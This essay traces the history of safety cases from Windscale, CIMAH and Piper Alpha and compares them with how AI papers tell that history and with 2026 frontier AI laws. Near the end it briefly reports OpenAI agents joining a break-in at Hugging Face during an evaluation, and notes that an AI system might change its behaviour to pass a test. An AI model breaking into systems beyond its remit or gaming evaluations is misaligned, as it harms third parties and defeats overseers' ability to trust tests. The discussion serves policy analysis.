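Engineers could not apply the chemical industry's calculations to platforms unchanged. Onshore research had concentrated on how fires, explosions and heavy gas clouds affected people at a distance. On a platform, the main danger was close by, and the gas was mostly methane, which walls and equipment could obstruct or channel in ways that were hard to predict. Analysts also had few offshore failure records, so they had to use failure rates from onshore plants. Mansfield expected this to make some calculated risks unrealistically high and perhaps hide which causes mattered most.

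Few of the methods were new. British engineers had used quantified risk assessment for reactors since the 1960s and for Canvey Island in the 1970s. Some oil companies had also begun formal safety assessments. In a paper published alongside Mansfield's, M. J. Wendes of BP recalled that the company had known for years that approved standards and certification would not reveal every way a major accident could happen. BP had introduced formal assessment mainly for new developments, but after Piper Alpha it had to assess 28 installations at once, while the whole industry was short of specialists.

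The main legal innovation was to combine a CIMAH-style document with a duty to demonstrate safety and a regulator's decision on whether the demonstration was good enough. The requirement for a temporary refuge was also new compared with CIMAH and came directly from the inquiry. The need for acceptance also made delays at HSE more serious. Chemical sites could keep running while HSE worked through its backlog of reports. Once the transitional arrangements ended, a platform could not operate without an accepted safety case, so a similar backlog offshore could have stopped oil production.

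## Where AI writing starts the history, and why 1988 stands out

AI researchers took up safety cases more than 30 years after Piper Alpha. Some of the papers that brought the idea into their field give no clear starting date, and others start with nuclear power in 1965, but none starts with the fire. They also don't mention CIMAH when introducing safety cases, so readers learn about nuclear sites or oil platforms but not about the chemical rules that came between them.

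### Four AI papers and their dates

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), was one of the first papers to propose safety cases for advanced AI. It introduces the safety case as a method "used in six industries in the UK" and gives no date. It focuses more on what a developer could argue, listing sixteen arguments and ranking each by how soon anyone could make it, how much confidence it could give and whether it would still work for very powerful AI. For the six industries, it cites *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* by Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), who wanted to find out what hospitals could learn from other industries.

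*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), published seven months later, gives a little more history. It places the origin of safety cases in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following design rules. For this it cites *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) by Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Buhl, Sett and colleagues write that after "accidents in the 1960s-80s", people doubted that design rules made companies think about safety comprehensively, citing a 2017 work by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York. They don't name the accidents. Those decades include Flixborough, Seveso and Piper Alpha, but not Windscale.

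The earliest accident mentioned in any of the four papers is the Windscale fire, in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025). They write that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the fire, and cite Lorna Arnold's history of it. They then turn to Piper Alpha, the King's Cross underground fire of 1987, the Clapham rail crash of 1988 and the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), the most recent of the four, also gives the date as 1965, citing the Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft over Afghanistan.

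| Paper | Earliest date or accident | Chemical industry | Source cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, March 2024 | None | Not named in the definition | Sujan and colleagues, 2016 |
| Buhl and colleagues, October 2024 | Unnamed accidents of the 1960s to 1980s | Petrochemicals named as an early user | Leveson, 2011; Kelly, 2017 |
| Habli and colleagues, March 2025 | Windscale, 1957; safety cases from 1965 | Not in the history | Arnold, 2016 |
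| Feakins and colleagues, March 2026 | 1965 | Named only as a field that needs safety assurance | Nimrod Review, 2009 |

These four papers are not a random sample. Those by Clymer and Buhl matter because many others rely on them. According to Feakins and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, two international reviews of AI safety research, use them to define safety cases, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw on the same work. The other two are by people trained in safety engineering, who are more likely to know its history. Ibrahim Habli of the University of York co-wrote both, so they amount to little more than one independent source for the date of 1965.

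Four papers are enough to disprove the claim that all AI writing starts in 1988, but not to show that such a start is rare. Suppose that a fraction p of all AI papers on safety cases began with Piper Alpha. The chance that four papers picked at random would include none of them is

(1 − p)^4

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.53, so even a random sample of four would be compatible with half of all AI papers starting the history with Piper Alpha. If the two York papers count as one, that value of p rises to about 0.63.

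Some AI papers start later still. Feakins and colleagues criticise a 2025 paper on company safety tests, by Dillon Bowen and colleagues, for its account of what British defence standards of 1997 required. In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, an aviation text, Zotov (2021) credits the Robens report of 1972 with the idea that an operator should "make a case" for safety, but starts the history that follows with the Piper Alpha oil platform.

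### What the history is used to support

The AI papers mention other industries mainly to recommend safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning in Clymer and Buhl as an argument that AI developers should use safety cases because safety-critical industries have used them and techniques from those industries can work for frontier AI. They object that the argument fails if AI researchers borrow the name without the techniques. In their view, AI researchers concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release, while safety engineers start the case at the design stage and maintain it until the system is dismantled.

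British nuclear practice supports them, since an operator had to justify a new reactor before building it. The chemical rules support them less well, because they also required reports on existing plants, and most of the first CIMAH reports described plants that had been running for years.

The objection also doesn't apply well to Buhl and colleagues. They argue that writing out the reasoning helps people find its weak points, and that a developer can choose methods that suit a fast-changing system. Both reasons would hold even if no industry had ever written a safety case. They also concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

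Sujan and colleagues, whom Clymer and colleagues cite, found that industries had adopted safety cases because the idea seemed sensible, without evidence that it prevented accidents. They mention a 2006 review of COMAH that found no direct evidence of reduced accident risks, and a study of the oil and gas industry in Australia and New Zealand, where people still accepted safety cases as the most effective way to manage safety. These people's opinion was informed, but they had invested heavily in the method.

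The "six industries" also use safety cases to very different degrees. The reviewers included car manufacturing because it had only recently begun to show an interest. Certifying a civil aircraft doesn't require a safety case, although flying has an extremely low accident rate. Buhl and colleagues list aviation among the industries that use safety cases, so a reader could easily conclude that regulators rely on them to approve airliners. Habli and colleagues write that safety cases have been an accepted method for "six decades", most notably in nuclear power, defence and the car industry. Of these, only nuclear power comes close to that figure. According to the 2016 review, it was in 1996 that British defence standards made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment.

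AI authors pass over the chemical industry, and so also miss an earlier argument about numerical limits on risk. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative definition of unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The limit that a British advisory committee derived from the Canvey Island studies, F = 0.1/N, would allow such an accident once in 10,000 years, so the AI figure is 1,000 times stricter. The comparison is loose, because the Canvey limit covered the dangers to one community, whereas people might use an AI system anywhere in the world. But a developer who proposed either figure would have to answer the Canvey residents' complaint that they had never agreed to the risk.

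### How the chemical rules dropped out

In 2016, Sujan and colleagues still included the chemical industry in their history, tracing the law on major chemical accidents to Seveso and naming COMAH as the British rules then in force. They didn't mention CIMAH, which COMAH had replaced, and had no particular reason to. Nine years later, Habli and colleagues listed the same nuclear, offshore and rail accidents but left out Seveso. Habli and Mark Sujan co-wrote both papers, so the omission can't be due to ignorance.

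Kelly, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, had already given a short history with no chemical accident in it at a workshop that contributed to the review. His slides, Kelly (2011), *Introduction to Safety Cases*, date Piper Alpha and Clapham to the 1990s. Both happened in 1988, and he may have been thinking of the regulations that followed them.

| Work | Accidents in its history | Chemical rules named |
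|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson, 2002 | Flixborough, Seveso, Bhopal, Sandoz, Piper Alpha | CIMAH and COMAH |
| Kelly, 2011 | Windscale, Piper Alpha, Clapham | None |
| Sujan and colleagues, 2016 | Windscale, Seveso, Piper Alpha, King's Cross, Clapham | COMAH |
| Habli and colleagues, 2025 | Windscale, Piper Alpha, King's Cross, Clapham, Grenfell Tower | None |

The most likely reason for the gap is lack of space. Kelly covered the history on one slide, and Habli and colleagues headed their section "A Very Brief Overview". Summaries that short can mention only a few accidents. Wilkinson, who had regulated major hazards for HSE and had a whole paper to work with, included the chemical rules in full.

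The 1965 date has its own history. In 2002 Wilkinson wrote, accurately for the law as it stood, that the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required a licence and that one of the standard licence conditions required a safety case. In 2011 Leveson wrote as though the Act itself required operators "to create and maintain a safety case". In 2016 a table by Sujan and colleagues said the nuclear industry adopted the approach with the 1965 Act, but their text traced the requirement to the 1959 Act, "with revision in 1965". A 2025 paper gave only the 1965 date. There is no proof that each author took the date from the one before, but the overlap between the 2016 and 2025 papers makes it likely in that case.

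The condition mattered more than the Act, because neither the 1959 Act nor the 1965 Act required operators to write a safety case. The later date would also make a reader of Habli and colleagues think that Britain took eight years to respond to the Windscale fire, when Parliament passed the licensing law in less than two.

Feakins and colleagues cite the Nimrod Review for the date, for the idea that safety cases belong to goal-setting regulation, and for the danger of "paper safety", meaning documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Haddon-Cave was well placed to write about paper safety because he had investigated a military aircraft whose safety case had failed, but his report is an indirect source for the history of nuclear licensing.

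The claim that safety cases began with Piper Alpha appears in Leveson's paper. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes her suggestion that the term "seems to have emerged" from Lord Cullen's report, and points out that she refers to the 1965 Act on the next page. In her abstract, Leveson attributes the term to HSE, which is closer to the truth, since a minister was already using it for the CIMAH reports in 1984. Wilkinson also corrects her statement that government oversight of safety in England started after Flixborough, since the Factory Inspectorate, which he had joined, dated from 1833.

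AI writing could have picked up the 1988 date from Leveson's paper, which both Buhl and colleagues and Habli and colleagues cite. But Buhl and colleagues cite it for the industries where safety cases began, and Habli and colleagues cite it for its criticism that there is little evidence for safety cases. Neither repeats the claim about Lord Cullen.

### Whether 1965 brought in goal-setting rules

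Habli and colleagues add that the adoption of safety cases in 1965 was part of a shift from "compliance-based to goal-based approaches", meaning from prescriptive rules to goal-setting ones. Little supports this date. Nuclear power had hardly any prescriptive rules for licensing to replace. As late as 1958, ministers had given the Central Electricity Generating Board no general directions about reactor breakdowns. The 1965 Act then consolidated the licensing system and left the minister free to write either prescriptive or goal-setting conditions.

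British safety law in general did not change direction in 1965. Factory law had contained goals since the early 1900s, and the power press regulations, a standard example of prescriptive rules, were made that same year. Seven years later the Robens committee was still complaining about the volume of detailed rules. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* quotes the committee's verdict that keeping them up to date was an "endless and increasingly hopeless task". In England alone, five government departments and seven inspectorates shared enforcement. Ministers went on issuing detailed offshore regulations until 1980.

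Other writers put the change later. Stroud (2026), in slides for the security company NCC Group, says a mass of prescriptive rules governed workplace safety until the mid-1970s and credits the 1974 Act with setting a goal instead. Sujan and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the shift had taken place "over the past 20 years", which would put its start in the mid-1990s. That fits defence and the railways, where safety cases arrived in that decade. Habli and Sujan have thus co-authored work giving two dates for the same shift, some 30 years apart.

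The 1974 Act has the best claim to be a turning point, because it placed general duties on employers across the economy and followed a report that had argued for them. Even so, it was a change of emphasis. Lord Cullen wanted some prescriptive rules alongside the offshore safety case, and Wilkinson says the two commonly coexist in one regime. Leveson went further and called the duty to write a safety case prescriptive in itself. Wilkinson accepts this only "in a narrow, academic sense", because the law lists what the document must cover but leaves its arguments to the operator. The same mixture appears in AI safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the arguments they can contain, and includes a class of arguments that a system is safe because it follows recognised standards.

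The supposed shift affects a current disagreement. Clymer and colleagues suggested that, with experience, arguments from safety cases could harden into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues reply that this would defeat the purpose, because safety cases come from goal-setting regulation and have to stay flexible. In Britain, however, the limits in a nuclear safety case became operating rules, and an offshore operator commits an offence if it ignores the procedures in its own case. These rules applied to one installation and the operator could revise them, with the regulator's agreement where necessary, so they were not the industry-wide standards that worry Feakins and colleagues. But they do show that a safety case can produce firm rules without losing its value.

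### Why Piper Alpha stands out

The officials who built the offshore regime thought the history began before 1988. In 1992 Barrell, who ran HSE's Offshore Safety Division, reported on progress since Lord Cullen's inquiry and started with the earlier explosion at Flixborough. Later writers have remembered Piper Alpha better, for several possible reasons.

The obvious reason 1988 stands out is the number of deaths. Piper Alpha killed 167 people, about six times the 28 killed at Flixborough, while Windscale and Seveso killed nobody at the time. According to Hansard, the energy secretary told MPs in 1990 that it was the most serious industrial accident in Britain for more than 50 years. The death toll explains why historians of safety cases always include Piper Alpha, but not why they leave out Flixborough, because the list by Habli and colleagues includes two accidents with similar death tolls,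 King's Cross (31) and Clapham (35).

Lord Cullen's inquiry also left a much clearer record. Its report explained why safety cases were needed, and Thompson and Taylor quote its first recommendation, which used the term "safety case". The law followed two years later. An author can describe that sequence in a sentence and cite one document. The chemical story takes much longer to tell because the court of inquiry into Flixborough did not propose safety reports. They grew out of the work of an expert committee, a draft regulation that Britain abandoned and a European directive named after an Italian accident. AI authors and the people they cite do use Lord Cullen's report in this way. Sujan and colleagues, for example, take from it the principle that a safety case should first reassure the operator and only secondly satisfy the regulator. It is a reasonable conjecture that they would have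 written more about the chemical rules if those had come with a similar document.

The name probably mattered as well. The 1984 regulations required a "report", while the offshore regulations of 1992 and the railway regulations of 1994 both had "Safety Case" in their titles. Habli and colleagues include nuclear power, offshore oil and the railways, where "safety case" was the usual term, and omit the chemical industry, which had a different official term. Leveson thought the term came from Lord Cullen, which is direct evidence that the name misled someone. But specialists knew that the two documents were related. Sujan and colleagues write "safety cases (or safety reports)" when they describe HSE's requirements. Newcomers who searched for "safety case" may have missed the chemical rules because of the name, but the York researchers can't have missed them for that reason.

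Secrecy is a weaker explanation. Nuclear operators did not normally publish their safety cases, and Macmillan kept the full report on Windscale from the public. But Sujan and colleagues note that safety cases are usually confidential in every industry, so the offshore ones were no easier to obtain. The safety case for building the Sizewell B nuclear station also received a great deal of public attention before the Piper Alpha fire, because it was the main document at an inquiry that lasted nearly two years.

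The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 renewed interest in Piper Alpha. Paterson records calls for the United States to replace its prescriptive offshore rules with something closer to the British regime, and the European Union passed a directive on offshore safety in 2013. American engineers and officials who had never needed to think about safety cases now had a reason to, and their example was the North Sea. Leveson's paper appeared in November 2011, and Wilkinson says it attracted particular attention in this debate. She had written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that the published North Sea figures did not support her claim. He was hardly neutral, since he had helped develop the British offshore regime and then advised the American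 investigators of Deepwater Horizon, but the lack of a source is easy to check.

It is well documented that Deepwater Horizon turned the argument about safety cases towards offshore oil, and AI authors cite Leveson's contribution to that argument. It may also have made Piper Alpha more prominent to them, but this is a guess. The four AI papers don't support it, since only Habli and colleagues mention Piper Alpha in their history, and they cite Lord Cullen's report directly.

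## How the nuclear and chemical rules compare with current AI safety law

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws on frontier AI. None of these laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on a lighter requirement that developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, but the US government has since come to worry about overregulation and has opposed state laws on frontier AI.

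### The laws and the bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose AI models that took more than 10^26 basic calculations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new model by the time of release. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

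New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that New York and California require identical frameworks and model reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day as New York's law, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor begin a year later.

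The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act's strictest duties for these models apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can designate other models. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a draft in which companies that sign the code promise to give the EU's AI Office a "Safety and Security Framework".

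Congress has passed none of its bills on frontier AI. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). In July, Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and transparency reports. The revised version sets no binding safety standards but would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a separate House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

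Federal law could also weaken the state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws while placing a duty of care on developers. By December, according to Transformer, none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

The table compares the AI safety laws already passed with the two British regimes. The CIMAH row covers the larger sites, which had to write safety reports.

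| Regime | What triggers the duty | What the company must write | Approval needed? | What the public can read | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licensing | Installing or operating a reactor or other listed plant | Safety case for each stage of the plant's life | Yes | List of licensed sites; normally not the safety case | Government departments; the Atomic Energy Authority until 1990 |
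| CIMAH | Listed quantities of dangerous substances | Safety report on each hazardous installation | No | Advice to neighbours; not the report | Military, nuclear, explosives, waste and extraction sites |
| California, in force | More than 10^26 calculations; for the framework, also revenue above $500 million | Company framework and a report on each new model | No | Both documents, with redactions | Developers below the thresholds |
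| New York, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement | No | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Universities' academic research; a state research consortium |
| Illinois, from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Same as California | Same as California; an outside auditor also writes a report | No | Framework, model reports and audit report, with redactions | Developers below the thresholds |
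| EU, in force | More than 10^25 calculations, or designation | Technical documentation, including on risk assessment | No | Summary of the training data | Models made solely for scientific research |

### How far the AI laws resemble CIMAH

Under the American state laws, as under CIMAH, a company writes a document and carries on without waiting for anyone to approve it. A nuclear operator needed the inspectors' consent to restart a reactor, but a Californian developer can publish its report on a model when it releases the model.

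New York's law comes a little closer to licensing, but its filing requirement is more like Britain's 1982 notification rules, through which HSE learned where the hazardous chemical sites were. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but it need not include anything about safety.

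The state laws differ from CIMAH in who can read the document. HSE received the whole safety report and kept it confidential. Anyone can read a Californian framework, but the developer may first remove trade secrets and anything that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must keep the full version for five years, but the Act does not require it to send that version to the state. The public therefore learns more than the neighbours of a chemical works did, though the regulator may learn less than HSE did.

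The documents also differ in scope. A CIMAH report dealt with one installation, while an AI framework is a policy for all of a company's models. The report on a new model is more specific, but it need only summarise the risk assessments. A large developer also sends the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks of using its models internally. This may be the closest match to a CIMAH report, because officials receive it in confidence.

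A more serious difference is that CIMAH backed the report with a general duty on chemical companies to be able to prove that their precautions were appropriate. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework and not to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. It does not set a standard for how safe the framework has to make the models, so a company that writes a weak framework and follows it has complied.

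However, a company that breaks its own framework can be punished. In New York the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. CIMAH's rule on safety reports did not require companies to follow what they had written. The British offshore regulations did, but HSE first had to accept the safety case, so it could reject procedures that were not worth following. If no regulator has to accept the framework, a developer has a reason to promise little or to be vague. Pistillo reports that critics already found companies' voluntary frameworks too vague. For example, observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. The penalties are also small. The $3 million maximum is 0.6% of the annual revenue at which a company becomes a large developer.

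The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an outside audit. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and cannot be paid according to the result. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but does not have to decide whether the models are safe enough. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report, so the private auditor may know considerably more about the company than officials do.

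The EU's rules are closer to CIMAH than the state laws are. Developers give most of the detailed information to the regulator rather than the public, and Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. HSE could likewise stop a dangerous chemical plant, even though it did not approve safety reports. The House "kill switch" bill would give the US government a similar power. Only a law like the MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on the developer, as nuclear licensing did on the operator, by requiring it to persuade the regulator before release.

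Approval before release could still come too late. The evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. This happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a rule about public release would not have covered the agents' actions. British nuclear inspectors expected a safety case before construction and another before commissioning. Kierans and colleagues argue for similarly early oversight of AI, partly because companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without outside regulators being able to see them.

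OpenAI has adopted something closer to this sequence than the law requires. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Pistillo recommended in January 2025 that companies commit to safety cases at several such milestones. OpenAI's system covers stages that a rule applying only at release would miss, but the company judges its own cases, much as the Atomic Energy Authority oversaw its own sites while it was exempt from licensing.

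### Tonnage, computing power and revenue

CIMAH's thresholds are often easier to defend than the AI ones because more of a dangerous chemical can usually do more damage. Wilson's calculations in the 1970s broadly supported the quantities proposed for Britain. But tonnage worked only because regulators set a different limit for each substance and, often, for each way of keeping it. A process plant needed a safety report if it held 50,000 tonnes of highly flammable liquid, 50 tonnes of chlorine or one kilogram of the dioxin TCDD. The largest limit is 50 million times the smallest. The American AI laws use a single figure for all frontier models, an approach that would have been useless for chemicals.

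Even separate limits missed some hazards. Ciba, for example, had to report on its acrylamide tanks but not on more dangerous ones. After Bhopal, the European authorities sharply cut the limit for phosgene, although the gas's toxicity had not changed. Tonnage was a useful first filter, but regulators had to keep correcting the limits.

Computing power has some of the same practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training begins, without agreeing with a regulator about what the model might do. Under California's law, officials who review the definitions should favour ones that a developer can apply early and an outsider can verify. Models trained with more computing power have also generally been more capable, so the measure is not arbitrary.

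The relationship changes over time, though. A tonne of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 1984, but developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing power. Pistillo gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. It outperformed two leading American models of the time on several benchmarks, at a stated training cost of $5.576 million. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed for training as six times the number of parameters (adjustable values) the model uses for each piece of text, multiplied by the number of pieces of text. DeepSeek's technical report gives these numbers as 37 billion and 14.8 trillion, so the total is about

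6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A model can therefore compete with the leaders of its day while falling well below both limits, though this doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 was dangerous. Training compute also doesn't account for what happens after training. The same model can do more harm if somebody runs thousands of copies or connects it to powerful tools.

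Revenue is less closely tied to hazard. It mainly shows whether a company can afford to comply, and under California's law officials are asked to keep the definition aimed at "well-resourced" developers. A small company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, but it does not need a framework. CIMAH also had two levels of duty, but a chemical company reached the higher level by holding more of a dangerous substance, not by earning more. According to Morrison Foerster, New York first defined large developers by their computing and then adopted California's revenue test. The change made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but it tied the law less closely to hazard. David Penhaligon objected in 1985 that the chemical rules did little about small firms, and his objection applies equally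 to a small AI developer with a powerful model.

California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law. From January 2027 state officials must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but changing them requires the legislature to act. The Commission can designate a model more quickly, and can consider its autonomy, test results and number of business users as well as computing power. Kierans and colleagues complain that it is unclear in which circumstances the Commission would do so. British nuclear law avoided thresholds by requiring a licence for every reactor not run by an exempt body, even a small one at a London college. Applied to AI, that approach would cover far too many harmless models.

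### Safety cases or specific rules

Buhl and colleagues compare laws that specify which tests and safeguards frontier AI developers must use with laws that let developers choose their own methods and defend them in a safety case. They argue that specific rules can go out of date and give companies little reason to improve on them. Safety cases also make developers, who know most about their systems, responsible for finding good precautions. But regulators then have to make harder judgments, companies may be treated differently from one another, and outsiders may struggle to check a long, technical and partly secret document. Either approach might make it easier for the industry to influence the regulator, since companies can lobby over the wording of rules or press for favours when officials review a safety case.

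They conclude that safety cases suit frontier AI, provided several conditions hold:

- nobody yet knows which precise precautions will keep the risk acceptable
- rules are slow to change once made
- developers know much more than regulators
- the risk is high enough to justify the cost
- there are few developers, and they can afford to comply

They consider most of these likely but rate high risk as only "possible" because experts disagree about it. They also want specific rules for risks that people understand better. As frontier models improve, regulators could turn the best practices from earlier safety cases into rules for models of similar ability.

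Flixborough supports much of this argument, because no legislator could have listed the right precautions for such an unusual plant. But specific rules suited power presses, whose dangers were familiar, and AI developers face some familiar dangers too. For example, legislators can require developers to protect a model's parameters from theft before anyone fully understands how the model works.

Buhl and colleagues argue that regulators need expertise both to write specific rules and to judge safety cases, so a regulator's capacity doesn't settle the choice between them. They think regulators could start using safety cases before building an effective review system, but that the cases can't achieve their purpose without a capable review body. Its staff would need to understand AI and risk assessment, and would need time to read each case in depth, the power to demand information, and access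 to the model. Governments might have to pay unusually high salaries to recruit them. Outside experts could help by repeating tests or by writing an opposing "risk case" to identify flaws in the developer's argument.

They are partly wrong about how other industries use safety cases. They write that regulators must approve a safety case before licensing onshore petrochemical plants, as is required for nuclear and offshore ones. HSE did not approve these plants' safety reports under either CIMAH or COMAH. The mistake makes approval look more common than it was.

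They also suggest that regulators could begin by receiving safety cases without the power to restrict a model, and gain experience before taking on stronger powers. This is a sensible response to a shortage of experts, but temporary arrangements can last. Under CIMAH, companies submitted reports for years before COMAH replaced the regulations in 1999 and HSE had published criteria for judging the reports.

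The number of cases might be manageable. If ten AI companies each released six substantially new models a year, a regulator would receive 60 safety cases. HSE received about 90 chemical reports a year between 1985 and 1992. But it built up a long backlog, and an AI company would be much less willing than a chemical company to wait a year for an answer. A similar backlog would delay releases if the law required approval; otherwise, the regulator might finish assessing a model only after the company had replaced it.

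### Objections to the comparison, and the replies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison most often point out that AI is software, changes quickly and comes mainly from private companies, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that even a loose comparison can be useful, because it can also show which policies would fail. Much of this debate concerns nuclear weapons and international treaties. Kierans and colleagues answer some of the criticism by comparing AI with civilian nuclear power stations instead.

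British history further weakens two of the objections. CIMAH applied mainly to private companies, and Parliament created nuclear licences for operators outside the state's atomic authority. People also disagreed about the risks while Britain was developing these regimes, as the debate over the £5 million limit on nuclear liability showed.

A stronger objection is that engineers understood reactors and chemicals much better than anyone understands frontier AI. They could calculate how hot a fuel channel would become or how far a cloud of chlorine might drift. But their knowledge was incomplete, as the oxidising bolts in the Magnox reactors and the unexplained reaction at Seveso showed. Inspectors rejected the safety case at Trawsfynydd because there was too little evidence about the steel. A regulator could also reject an AI safety case because there was too little evidence about the model.

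That reply applies less well to advanced AI. Nuclear and chemical engineers could usually say which measurements would fill the gap, even if the operator found them too expensive. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate the safety of much more capable AI systems. They also say that a system might change its behaviour to pass a test, which a steel sample can't do. If developers could not produce the necessary evidence at any price, a strict approval rule would in effect ban the most capable models. Buhl and colleagues accept this consequence for sufficiently advanced systems, because they think a developer shouldn't deploy one without reasonable confidence that its risks are acceptable.

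Nuclear and chemical plants also stayed in one place. An inspector could visit a reactor and stop it from restarting, but a company that publishes a model's parameters can't recall every copy. Some of the works that Hatz reviews therefore propose controlling the advanced chips used for training, as governments control nuclear fuel. This could help before a company releases a model but would do little about copies already in circulation, so the timing of approval matters more for AI than it did for a plant.

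The speed of AI development causes a different problem. Reactors took years to build, and CIMAH gave most existing sites until 1989 to submit their reports, whereas a developer may change a model several times in a year. Handling change was also the central weakness of chemical safety reports, as the accident near Widnes showed. Nuclear licences dealt with change by requiring the operator to justify each modification. Buhl and colleagues sketch an AI version in which the safety case leaves a margin for improvements after the assessment. The margin covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and from further training that uses over 10% of the computing power of the initial training. Once improvements had used up this margin, the developer would have to write a new case. The regulator would not have to review every small update, but the system relies on the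 developer to predict how much a small change could add to the model's abilities.

Britain's first nuclear power stations shared a basic type of reactor, so inspectors could deal with common problems together. Chemical plants varied much more, and CIMAH still required reports on them, so the objection that Britain had only a few standard designs to regulate applies more to nuclear power than to chemicals. AI models vary too, but a few companies make most of the leading ones, so a regulator could learn how each company works and apply that knowledge to the company's next model.

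The hardest difference to address is that frontier models have so many uses. The operator of a chlorine depot can list the main ways the gas might escape. Buhl and colleagues concede that it is virtually impossible to assess every way people might use a general-purpose model, and suggest that some safety cases may have to cover particular applications instead. The state laws narrow the task by concentrating on a few kinds of catastrophe. Even so, a developer that releases a model to the public has to consider what millions of strangers might get it to do, while CIMAH did not make a chlorine producer responsible for what its customers did with the chlorine. Kierans and colleagues see a closer precedent in nuclear liability, which holds an operator responsible for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate. They want AI companies to bear similar responsibility for misuse. Under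 New York's law, a developer can still argue in court that somebody else was responsible.
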